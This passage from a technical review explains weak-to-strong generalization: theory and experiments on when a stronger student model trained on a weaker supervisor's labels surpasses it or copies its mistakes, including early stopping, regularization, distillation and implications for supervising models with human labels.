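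Stopping even earlier can remove the exaggeration by luck. At $t = 1.25$ the weight on quality has reached about 10, the correct value, and the student's error is nearly zero. A student trained on clean labels for the same time would have reached only $50 + 7.1a$, with a squared error of about 8.2. Li and Cai note that, for linear students in general, errors in the labels can cancel part of what the student hasn't yet learned.

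### How much a wider network can gain

Medvedev and colleagues studied random-feature networks, in which the hidden layer's incoming weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights. The supervisor has few hidden units and reaches its lowest possible squared error on ground truth. The student has far more units (infinitely many in the main theorems), starts with its output weights at zero and trains on the supervisor's labels.

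The supervisor makes mistakes because its few random units can't express the truth exactly. Its best approximation includes spurious components, many of them in directions that the student learns slowly. The theorems that guarantee a gain assume that the truth lies entirely in directions the student learns quickly, so they assume from the start that the student learns the truth before it learns the errors in the slow directions.

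Scale the errors so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, and let $L$ be the supervisor's error. Medvedev and colleagues prove that, whatever the stopping time,

$$\text{student's error} \;\ge\; \frac{\left(\sqrt{1 + 3L} - \sqrt{1 - L}\right)^2}{4} \;\ge\; \tfrac{3}{4}L^2$$

A short calculation shows where the square comes from. Suppose the supervisor outputs a share $c$ of the truth plus an uncorrelated error with mean square $e^2$. Because training has already minimized its loss, scaling its output up or down can't help, which requires $e^2 = c - c^2$. Its error is then $(1 - c)^2 + e^2 = 1 - c$. A student that removes all of the spurious part but keeps the same share of the truth still falls short by $1 - c$, so its squared error is $(1 - c)^2$, the square of the supervisor's error. (The supervisor in the two-component example is not optimally trained, since scaling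 its output down would help. That is why its student can reach errors far below this limit.)

The limit matters most when the supervisor is poor. With a supervisor error of 0.1, the student's error could be as low as about 0.009. With 0.5 it is at least 0.19, and with 0.9 at least 0.65. Using each student to label data for the next doesn't remove the limit. If the first supervisor has an error of 0.5, every later student in the chain has an error of at least 0.086. These bounds apply to random-feature networks and may not hold for other networks.

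Students whose training stops at the right time can come close to the limit. For networks with linear hidden units, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error can shrink as the square of the supervisor's error, up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the best students' errors shrank roughly as the supervisor's error to the power 1.85.

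### Which stopping times help

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) work out how every stopping time affects the student's error in the same kind of network. They split the error into a squared bias, which falls during training as the student learns the truth, and a variance, which rises as the student picks up errors caused by the supervisor's particular random units. The total error is 1 at the start and equals the supervisor's error with unlimited training.

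The truth can be written as a sum of spherical harmonics, which are functions on a sphere that play the role of sine waves. Harmonics of higher degree vary more rapidly. With inputs in $d$ dimensions, the student needs a training time of order $d^{k+1}$ to learn components of degree $k$. A supervisor with $d^\alpha$ hidden units can learn components of degree below $\alpha$, and most of its error lies near degree $\alpha$. A developer should therefore stop training after the student has learned the truth's highest degree but before it reaches degree $\alpha$.

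For example, suppose the truth has degree 2 and the supervisor has $d^5$ units, so its error is of order $d^{-3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the student's error is as follows.

| Highest degree learned before stopping | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $d^{-6}$ |
| 4 | $d^{-5}$ |
| 6 | $d^{-3}$, the same as the supervisor's |

(ReLU networks of this kind have no components of degree 3 or 5.)

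Sometimes no single stopping time works for every component of the truth. If the truth also has a small degree-4 component, with a mean square of order $d^{-5}$, the student has to train longer to learn it, and in the meantime it copies the supervisor's degree-4 errors. The best achievable error rises from order $d^{-6}$ to $d^{-5}$, which is still much lower than the supervisor's.

Early stopping helps less if the truth has a component beyond the supervisor's capacity. Suppose the supervisor has only $d^3$ units, and degree 4 accounts for a share of the truth proportional to $1/d$. The supervisor leaves almost all of that component out of its labels, so the student, as Oliveira and Paquette put it, "cannot recover what the teacher could not represent". The supervisor and the student both have errors of order $1/d$, so early stopping improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor.

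For ReLU networks, these results depend on an assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. Simulations in up to 28 dimensions agreed closely with the formulas.

### When the student learns more than the supervisor could represent

That limit applies to a student that starts from zero and learns a truth made of uncorrelated parts. It can fail if a part the supervisor can't use tends to occur with one it can. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyze such a case in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. Their motivating example is photographs of dogs, where the face is easy to learn and the tail is harder.

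In their model, some inputs contain only easy signals, some only hard signals, and some both. Every input also contains noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can't use the hard signals, so it does no better than guessing when they occur alone. When both kinds are present, it uses the easy signal to label the input correctly. A nonlinear student can learn the hard signals from these correctly labeled inputs, and then use them to label the inputs that contain only hard signals.

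Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, there is an early point in training at which the student gives the true answer on every training example, including those the supervisor mislabeled, and its error on new examples is close to zero. In a simulation where 30% of inputs had only hard signals, the supervisor's test accuracy was 85.1%, about what one would expect if it guessed on those inputs. A student trained on 20,000 of the supervisor's labels reached nearly perfect test accuracy while still disagreeing with many of them. Further training increased its agreement with the labels but lowered its test accuracy.

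Oh and colleagues prove the early improvement but only observe the later harm, which they suggest comes from an imbalance in the gradients. With cross-entropy and two possible answers, each example pulls on the student's output in proportion to the probability that the student gives to the answer *not* on the label. Once the student is 99% confident in the true answers, each wrong label pulls 99 times as hard as each right one. The supervisor's guesses also depend on the noise in the input, so a student that keeps training can learn to predict them.

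A pretrained student may not need the supervisor for the hard part of a task. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires both reasoning and vocabulary. The supervisor knows the vocabulary but can't learn the reasoning, which the student already has from pretraining. They prove that, in a simple two-layer network, one gradient step on the supervisor's labels can teach the student the easy part without erasing the hard part. They warn that too much training on those labels could make the student forget what it already knew.

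### Penalizing large weights

A developer can also limit what the student learns without stopping early. Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error. In the one-weight example, the total is $k(w - \beta)^2 + \lambda w^2$, which is lowest when the student keeps a share

$$\frac{k}{k + \lambda}$$

of the supervisor's weight. Like early stopping, this keeps more of the components with high $k$. In the two-component example, $\lambda = 0.05$ keeps 95% of the truth and 17% of the error. The student's squared error is then about 0.0048, close to the best that any ridge penalty can do here and far below the supervisor's 0.09. The student can train to convergence without losing this advantage, because the penalty has changed which function has the lowest training objective.

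If all features have equal variance, the penalty shrinks the true and erroneous parts of the supervisor's weights by the same factor. This can still help when the supervisor has fitted too much noise. Suppose the true weights have variance 1 and the supervisor's estimates of them add independent noise with variance 0.25. A student that multiplies every estimate by 0.8 reduces the average squared error from 0.25 to $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 \times 0.25 = 0.20$. If the supervisor had already made this adjustment, shrinking its weights further would increase the error.

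Moniri and Hassani prove a version of this for ridge regression with many equally varying features. If the supervisor learned $d$ weights from $n$ labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$, its best penalty is $\sigma^2 d/n$. With 500 features, 2,000 labels and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.25. A student trained with an ordinary ridge penalty can't beat a supervisor whose own penalty was at or above this value. If the supervisor's penalty was too small, the result depends on how many labels the student has:

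- With more labels than features, any sufficiently small positive penalty makes the student better than its supervisor.
- With fewer labels than features, the student's penalty has to fall within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works.

This kind of gain only corrects a fault in the supervisor's training, which the developer might have avoided by choosing a better penalty. A student can beat even a well-tuned supervisor if the student's penalty is lighter in directions that matter for the task. Moniri and Hassani model this with one favored direction and vary its correlation with the truth. In their simulations, the student beat the best-tuned supervisor over some range of penalties when the correlation was strong, but never when it was weak. They interpret the favored direction as something the student learned in pretraining.

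*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that a properly regularized student's error can fall at a faster rate than its supervisor's as their resources grow.

### Too few labels to copy the supervisor

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies a setting without early stopping or penalties. A supervisor fits a linear function of $p$ features to fewer than $p$ noisy labels. A student then fits the same kind of function to $m$ new inputs labeled by the supervisor. Both fit their labels perfectly, and when several solutions do so, both choose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

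If $m$ is at least $p$, the labels determine all $p$ of the supervisor's weights, and the student copies them exactly. With fewer labels, the student recovers only the projection of those weights onto the $m$-dimensional space that its inputs span. On average, it keeps a share of the supervisor's weight in each direction, with larger shares in directions where the inputs vary more. The shares add up to $m$. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, each share is $m/p$, and the paper finds that the student can't improve on the supervisor. If some directions vary much more than others, the student may lose more of the supervisor's error than of its useful signal.

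A student trained on too few labels misses too much of the truth to beat its supervisor. In simulations with 400 features, where the variance of the $i$th feature was $i^{-1.8}$, students were worse than their supervisor with fewer than about 17 labels. With more labels they were better, until the advantage disappeared at 400 labels. When variance fell more steeply, as $i^{-2.2}$, students needed about 38 labels to beat their supervisor.

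The favorable range can lack a lower limit or have a gap. With noisier supervisor training data, students in the first setting were ahead at every number of labels below 400. In the second setting, they were ahead with one or two labels, fell behind, and moved ahead again at around 29. The paper also cites a study of language models in which adding supervisor-labeled data eventually removed the student's gain.

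A second setting uses random-feature networks in which the student is wider than its supervisor. The smaller of the label count and the student's width determines how much of the supervisor's error the student leaves out. In one example, the input has 400 dimensions, 20 of which determine the true labels, and the supervisor has 16 random features while the student has 320. The paper's formulas for large networks predict that the student beats its supervisor with between about 45 and 143 labels, doesn't from there to about 649, and does again above that. In the upper range, more labels only help, because the student has fewer features than the input has dimensions and so can't copy its supervisor however many labels it gets. If both the label count and the student's width exceeded 400, the student would copy its supervisor exactly.

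Oh and colleagues found a similar dependence on the number of labels in their nonlinear students. With 75 labels, a student that fitted them all was about as accurate as its supervisor. With 2,000, it also fitted the labels but became more accurate than the supervisor, without early stopping. They then tested students on handwritten digits, with some digits made very faint and noise added around the edges. The supervisors were about 86% accurate. Students scored 84.6% with 500 labels, 88.3% with 1,000, 88.5% with 1,500, 87.4% with 2,000 and 86.6% with 2,500. The rise and fall match the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because there were only five runs per setting, with standard deviations of up to four points.

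A student with too few labels has zero training loss, so it isn't underfitting in the usual sense. But its predictions would differ from its supervisor's labels on new inputs, so it hasn't reached the lowest *expected* loss, which is the quantity in the argument about proper scoring rules. When several sets of weights fit the labels, the student's inductive bias toward small weights determines which set it learns. This bias stops mattering once there are enough labels to determine every weight.

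Limited data is therefore consistent with the claim that a student can surpass its supervisor only through inductive bias, underfitting or early stopping. But the student need not have a different bias from its supervisor or greater capacity, since applying the same rule twice was enough in the linear case.

### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping is only useful if the developer knows when to stop. The usual method is to hold back some labeled examples and stop when the model's performance on them gets worse. If the held-back labels come from the same supervisor, this can favor imitation. In the original two-component example, the student's squared error against the supervisor's labels and against the truth develop as follows:

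| Training time | Error against supervisor's labels | Error against truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.224 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.081 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| 500 | 0.000004 | 0.089 |

The error against the supervisor's labels keeps falling long after the student has started to get worse. A developer who watches only this error would keep training until the advantage had almost disappeared. Using it to choose a penalty or the number of labels has the same problem.

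Held-back labels from the supervisor are more useful when its errors are random. A student can memorize random mistakes in its training labels, but this doesn't help it predict the random mistakes in other labels. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show that if there are $c$ possible answers and a share $\eta$ of labels is wrong, with the mistakes spread evenly and independent of the input, then

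$$\text{error on noisy labels} = \eta + \left(1 - \frac{c\,\eta}{c - 1}\right) \times \text{error on clean labels}$$

With two possible answers and a 30% chance that any label is flipped, a model's expected error on the noisy labels is 0.3 plus 0.4 times its true error. The model that does best on the noisy labels therefore also does best on clean ones, as long as the factor multiplying the true error (0.4 here) is positive. There is also a proof that no other kind of label noise gives this guarantee for every dataset and every set of models.

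In practice, stopping by noisy labels worked in more settings than the theory guaranteed. Toner and Storkey trained neural networks on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions each. In 93% of these settings, stopping by noisy labels was at least as accurate as stopping by clean ones, or within the range of uncertainty. On handwritten digits with evenly spread errors, cross-entropy training without early stopping ended at 34% accuracy, compared with 88% for either stopping method. The two methods' results began to diverge as soon as the noise made a wrong label more common than the right one. This is also when the best-fitting student starts to repeat its supervisor's mistakes, so stopping by noisy labels fails when the developer most needs it.

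Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, choose when to stop training without using held-back labels. After each pass through the training data, they count how many of the network's predictions on that data have changed, and average the count over recent passes. They choose the first point where the average stops falling and begins to rise. In their experiments, this point usually came just before the network began to fit many of the wrong labels. Fitting those labels also disturbed its predictions on correctly labeled examples.

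They tested this on datasets with mislabeled examples, not on a weak model's labels. A student may learn a supervisor's predictable errors too smoothly to produce such a signal. In the two-component example, the student's output changes more and more slowly throughout training, so there is no turning point to detect.

Li and Cai show that a developer may need clean labels to tell whether a student will beat its supervisor. Their result also covers linear students trained with early stopping.

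## What language models copy from weaker supervisors

When a task has known answers, researchers can count how many of a supervisor's mistakes a language model repeats. Burns and colleagues did this with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They fine-tuned students on three kinds of task:

- *Language tasks.* They converted 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into questions with two possible answers. The labels were the supervisor's probabilities.
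- *Chess puzzles.* The student had to find the best move in a position, after training on the supervisor's chosen moves in 50,000 other positions.
- *Reward modeling.* The student had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) varied greatly between tasks. On the language tasks, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. In chess, it was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when student and supervisor were close in size. For a given chess supervisor, it fell as the student grew. In reward modeling, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

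Training on a much weaker model's moves made some large students worse at chess than they were before any fine-tuning. When Burns and colleagues passed the labels through two models of intermediate size, each training the next, PGR in chess improved, especially for the largest students. The same method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

### Signs of copying

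Burns and colleagues expected that a student with unlimited data would imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. Their students had limited data, but some still moved toward imitation during training. In reward modeling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on ground truth often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. Every example was still new to the student, so the drop can't have come from memorizing individual labels. The student was learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to test questions.

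The researchers measured the damage by stopping each run at its point of highest true accuracy, which a developer without clean labels couldn't do. This raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modeling. On language tasks it raised PGR by 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by 0.10 compared with choosing the stopping point by held-back supervisor labels. Supervisor labels therefore secured only about a third of the possible gain. (All these gains may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck.)

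Agreement between student and supervisor on test questions is another measure of copying. Suppose there are two possible answers and the supervisor's accuracy is $s$. Let $k$ be the share of its mistakes that the student repeats, and $m$ the share of its correct answers that the student gets wrong. Then

$$\text{agreement} - s = (1-s)\,k - s\,m$$

$$\text{agreement} - \text{student's accuracy} = (1-s)(2k-1)$$

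A student's agreement with its supervisor is higher than the supervisor's accuracy when the student repeats more mistakes than it adds. It is also higher than the student's own accuracy when the student repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right, and its student repeats 20 of the 30 mistakes, corrects the other 10 and adds 4. The student is right on 76 questions and agrees with the supervisor on 86.

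Students trained with plain fine-tuning agreed with their supervisors at a consistently high rate, often noticeably above the supervisors' accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at every model size. Students trained with the auxiliary confidence loss copied fewer mistakes and were usually more accurate. In a few of the most successful cases, they agreed with the supervisor less often than they were correct, which means they repeated fewer than half of its mistakes.

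A student may repeat its supervisor's mistake without having copied it, because some questions mislead both models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared students trained on a supervisor's labels with the same models trained on ground truth. It paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the language tasks. On test questions where the supervisor was wrong and the truth-trained student was right, students trained on the supervisor's labels were right 71.9% of the time. On the other 28.1% they gave the supervisor's wrong answer, although the same models could learn to answer correctly.

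Some of that 28.1% may be chance, since two training runs of the same model can also disagree. But Goel and colleagues used the confidence loss, so plain fine-tuning might well have produced more copying. Following the labels also helped on some questions. Students trained on the supervisor's labels were right 42.2% of the time when the supervisor was right and the truth-trained student was wrong. Overall, their accuracy rose from 75.1% before training to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the supervisors and 86.3% for the truth-trained students. That gives a PGR of about 0.46.

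A student's answers may also show more copying than its internal activations do. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used ground-truth labels to train a linear classifier to read the correct answer from a model's activations. The classifier was 72% accurate on the original pretrained models and 78% accurate on the same models after they had been fine-tuned on a weaker model's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on ground truth gave 82%. The 78% was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the fine-tuned students' own answers. Training on faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the students' activations, even though the students' own answers repeated some of the errors.

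### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller ones did on questions the supervisor got wrong, although both had trained on the same labels without early stopping. Overall agreement also fell with student size in chess and reward modeling. Copying therefore depends on more than capacity, which alone would lead larger students to copy more.

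This is compatible with the drop in accuracy during training, which affected students much larger than their supervisors. A large student can become far more accurate than its supervisor early in training, so it has more accuracy to lose as it learns the supervisor's mistakes. It can still finish with fewer of those mistakes than a small student.

A student can agree less with its supervisor without becoming more accurate. A chess position usually has dozens of legal moves, so a student can replace its supervisor's bad move with a different bad one. With the smallest supervisors, larger students agreed with the supervisor less but found the best move about as often as smaller students did.

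Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They point to similar findings about distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Stanton and colleagues (2021) and Furlanello and colleagues (2018) found it surprisingly hard to make a student network match its teacher's predictions, even when the student had enough capacity. The tests with artificial errors support this explanation, since students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

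Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a larger student might help. For squared error, they give a condition under which the student converges to the average of the supervisors that could have produced that student, and they show that making the student larger can ensure this. Averaging cancels mistakes that only one supervisor makes but keeps those they all share. On this account, a larger student would still copy a widespread misconception.

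A larger pretrained model probably also knows more about the task beforehand, so in Bayesian terms it needs more labels to change its answers. In experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues on small transformers, wider networks moved more readily from a general rule to memorizing their training tasks. This seems to suggest the reverse, but those networks learned everything from the experiment's own data and had no earlier knowledge for the labels to overcome.

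### Distillation with much more data

If larger students copy less only because labels are scarce, they should copy more when given enough labels. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple tested something close to this in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters from scratch on the outputs of other models. At each position in a text, the supervisor (the "teacher" in distillation research) assigned a probability to every possible next token, and the student minimized its KL divergence from those probabilities. The supervisor had learned from real web text. The student read a separate portion of the same collection, but its training targets didn't indicate which token actually came next. They then scored both models by their cross-entropy on real text.

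In one experiment, student models larger than their supervisor trained on its labels for between 8 and 512 billion tokens. The students reached a lower loss on real text than the supervisor, but only within a limited range of token counts. With more tokens, their loss rose again and eventually matched the supervisor's.

According to Busbridge and colleagues, a student larger than its supervisor can represent the supervisor's function, and it reproduces that function everywhere once it has seen the supervisor's outputs on enough kinds of text. They add that this doesn't explain why the student did better than the supervisor before that point.

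Too little data also kept larger students from overtaking their supervisors. The gain therefore appeared in an intermediate range of data sizes, as the theory in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* predicts for simpler models. That paper calls the distillation result the first known evidence of this pattern in large language models. The experiment shows only the pattern's overall shape, not where the range begins and ends, which the theory calculates for linear models.

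Busbridge and colleagues also found that a given student always diverged more from a more capable supervisor. This suggests that a small model's outputs aren't inherently hard for a larger one to learn, which makes scarce data a more likely reason for the failure to copy in fine-tuning. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the divergence covers all of a supervisor's outputs and not just its mistakes.

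### Which experiment tests the limit

The fine-tuning and distillation studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Fine-tuning (2023) | Distillation (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | Pretrained on human text | Untrained |
| Supervisor's labels | One answer or probability per question | A probability for every possible next token |
| Amount of data | One fixed set per task | 8 to 512 billion tokens |
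| Ground truth | Known answers or human preferences | Real text |
| Result for students larger than the supervisor | Nearly always better than the supervisor | Better only in an intermediate range |

The argument about lowest loss applies to a student that can represent the supervisor's label distribution, has practically unlimited labels and trains until it fits them. The distillation study comes much closer to these conditions, so it is the better test of what happens in this limit. The students in the fine-tuning study could probably represent the label distribution but had far fewer labels. Their positive PGR shows what happens before the limit, where developers usually stop fine-tuning.

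The distillation result fits the argument well but is an incomplete test of it. Two models can have the same average loss and make different mistakes, so matching losses don't prove that the student copied each error. Real text is also an unusual ground truth because people write false things, so a lower loss here means better prediction of web pages, not more accurate beliefs. Since the students started untrained, the experiment doesn't show how many labels it would take to overcome what a pretrained model has already learned.

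### Experiments since then

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a student of 1.7 billion parameters with 24 different supervisors, some weaker and some stronger than the student. They combined distillation, weighted by $\alpha$, with ordinary training on real text, weighted by $1-\alpha$. One supervisor had only 0.7 billion parameters and had trained on 30 billion tokens, compared with the student's 50 billion. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it still improved the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks by an average of 1.3% over training on text alone, but the student became 1.2% worse at predicting text like its training data.

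With unlimited data, the combined loss is lowest at

$$p = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{supervisor}}$$

If a word comes next 60% of the time and the supervisor gives it a probability of 40%, a student with $\alpha = 0.2$ learns to give it 56%. The student keeps a fifth of the supervisor's error, while a student trained only on text would have none. The weak supervisor's help must therefore come from limited data or incomplete training. Lu and Liu found that training only on the supervisor's outputs was generally worse than training on a mixture. They gave every student the same 50 billion tokens, so their experiments don't show how the benefit changes with more data.

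For fine-tuning, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, give recent results for several student sizes. They trained students from two open model families on a smaller model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The supervisors were 52.6% accurate in the Qwen3 family and 43.1% in OLMo2. PGR, calculated from the accuracies they report, looks excellent:

| Supervisor and student | Before training | Trained on supervisor's labels | Trained on ground truth | PGR before training | PGR after training |
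|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| OLMo2, 1B to 7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| OLMo2, 1B to 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Most of this PGR was there before the students were trained on any labels, because they were already much better than their supervisors. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure the share of the improvement from ground-truth training that the supervisor's labels also produce. In OLMo2, this share fell from 91% to 48% to 12% as the student grew. In Qwen3, it varied between 71% and 87% with no steady trend, and was 87% for the largest student. These results show that a larger student doesn't reliably gain more from weak labels, but they don't include agreement with the supervisor's mistakes.

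The same researchers then used a different set of questions with known answers to train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each label was correct. When they kept only the labels this network rated most likely to be correct, the largest OLMo2 student reached 80.9%, almost as high as with ground truth. Wrong labels were therefore probably the main reason for its poor result in plain training. But the filter also tended to keep easier questions, which may have helped by itself.

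Filtering can also remove questions that the student needs. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that students from three model families overfitted to wrong labels on maths problems. According to the paper, simply discarding those labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) combines theory with language-model experiments and concludes that students should avoid excessive training on a weak model's labels.

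The gain also depends on how similar the two models' errors are before training begins. Goel and colleagues measure this by comparing the agreement they observe with the agreement expected by chance, given each model's accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. If they agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full version uses the models' probabilities. Across the 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more where their errors were less similar to the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy between student and supervisor, and controlling for those differences reduced the correlation to −0.35. The remaining correlation is modest, but it supports Li and Cai's theoretical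 point that a supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine its value to a student.

Similar errors can limit the student's gain even if it copies nothing from the supervisor, because the supervisor's labels can't correct a mistake that both models already make. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that continues, training models on each other's labels may bring smaller gains.

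Across recent experiments, students learn some of their supervisors' mistakes, and long training can make this worse. The results conflict on whether larger students are less susceptible. None of these experiments fine-tuned a large pretrained model on more and more labels from a weaker one until the larger model's answers stopped changing. Doing so would show directly whether prior knowledge only delays imitation or can prevent it.

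### How a small model differs from a human supervisor

Burns and colleagues give two reasons for caution, and both suggest that experiments with small models could understate how much a student would copy from people. The first, which they call *imitation saliency*, is that a student may find people's mistakes easier to predict than those of a small model. In the extreme case, where the researchers put the supervisor's label in the prompt, most of the gain disappeared.

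Canavan and colleagues offer indirect evidence that a method's labels can follow a prominent opinion instead of the truth. In their maths test, adding a professor's randomly chosen opinion to the prompt lowered the accuracy of most of the alternatives to human labels by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the verb tense by less than 2. In another test, where the methods judged whether political statements were true, nearly all of them produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The study did not test fine-tuning on a weaker model's labels, so it shows only that features such as opinions and politics can be easier for a method to pick up than truth.

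The second reason, *pretraining leakage*, is that the student already saw people do many of the language tasks well during pretraining. On many of the tasks, giving the largest models five correct examples in a prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them, which suggests the relevant knowledge was easy to draw out. The chess results have a similar weakness, since the pretraining data included games between strong players. Nobody has written down the answers to questions that no human can solve, and a model that has worked out those answers may not produce them as readily.

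One experiment suggests that leakage doesn't fully explain why students outperform their supervisors. Burns and colleagues used the image classifier AlexNet to label images for students that had previously learned only from unlabeled pictures, and the students became much more accurate than AlexNet. This setup avoids leaked answers, but people can easily recognize the categories, so the result may not carry over to superhuman tasks.

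In reward modeling, the "ground truth" was a person's choice between two responses. A student with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 1 would predict human choices as well as the same model trained directly on them. If people preferred longer answers regardless of quality, learning that preference would count as success. The low PGR shows that students failed to recover human judgments from a small model's imitation of them, but not whether students would avoid copying mistakes in the human judgments themselves.

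Researchers can reduce these problems by using human supervisors who are worse at a task than the experts who check the work. Burns and colleagues suggest testing whether children of about eight could supervise a strong model. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) partly does this, using both small language models and people working under time limits as unreliable supervisors. Hurried people make human mistakes, which a language model may have seen in training. But many of these are slips that the same person would correct with more time, whereas an expert who misunderstands a problem will label it wrongly every time.
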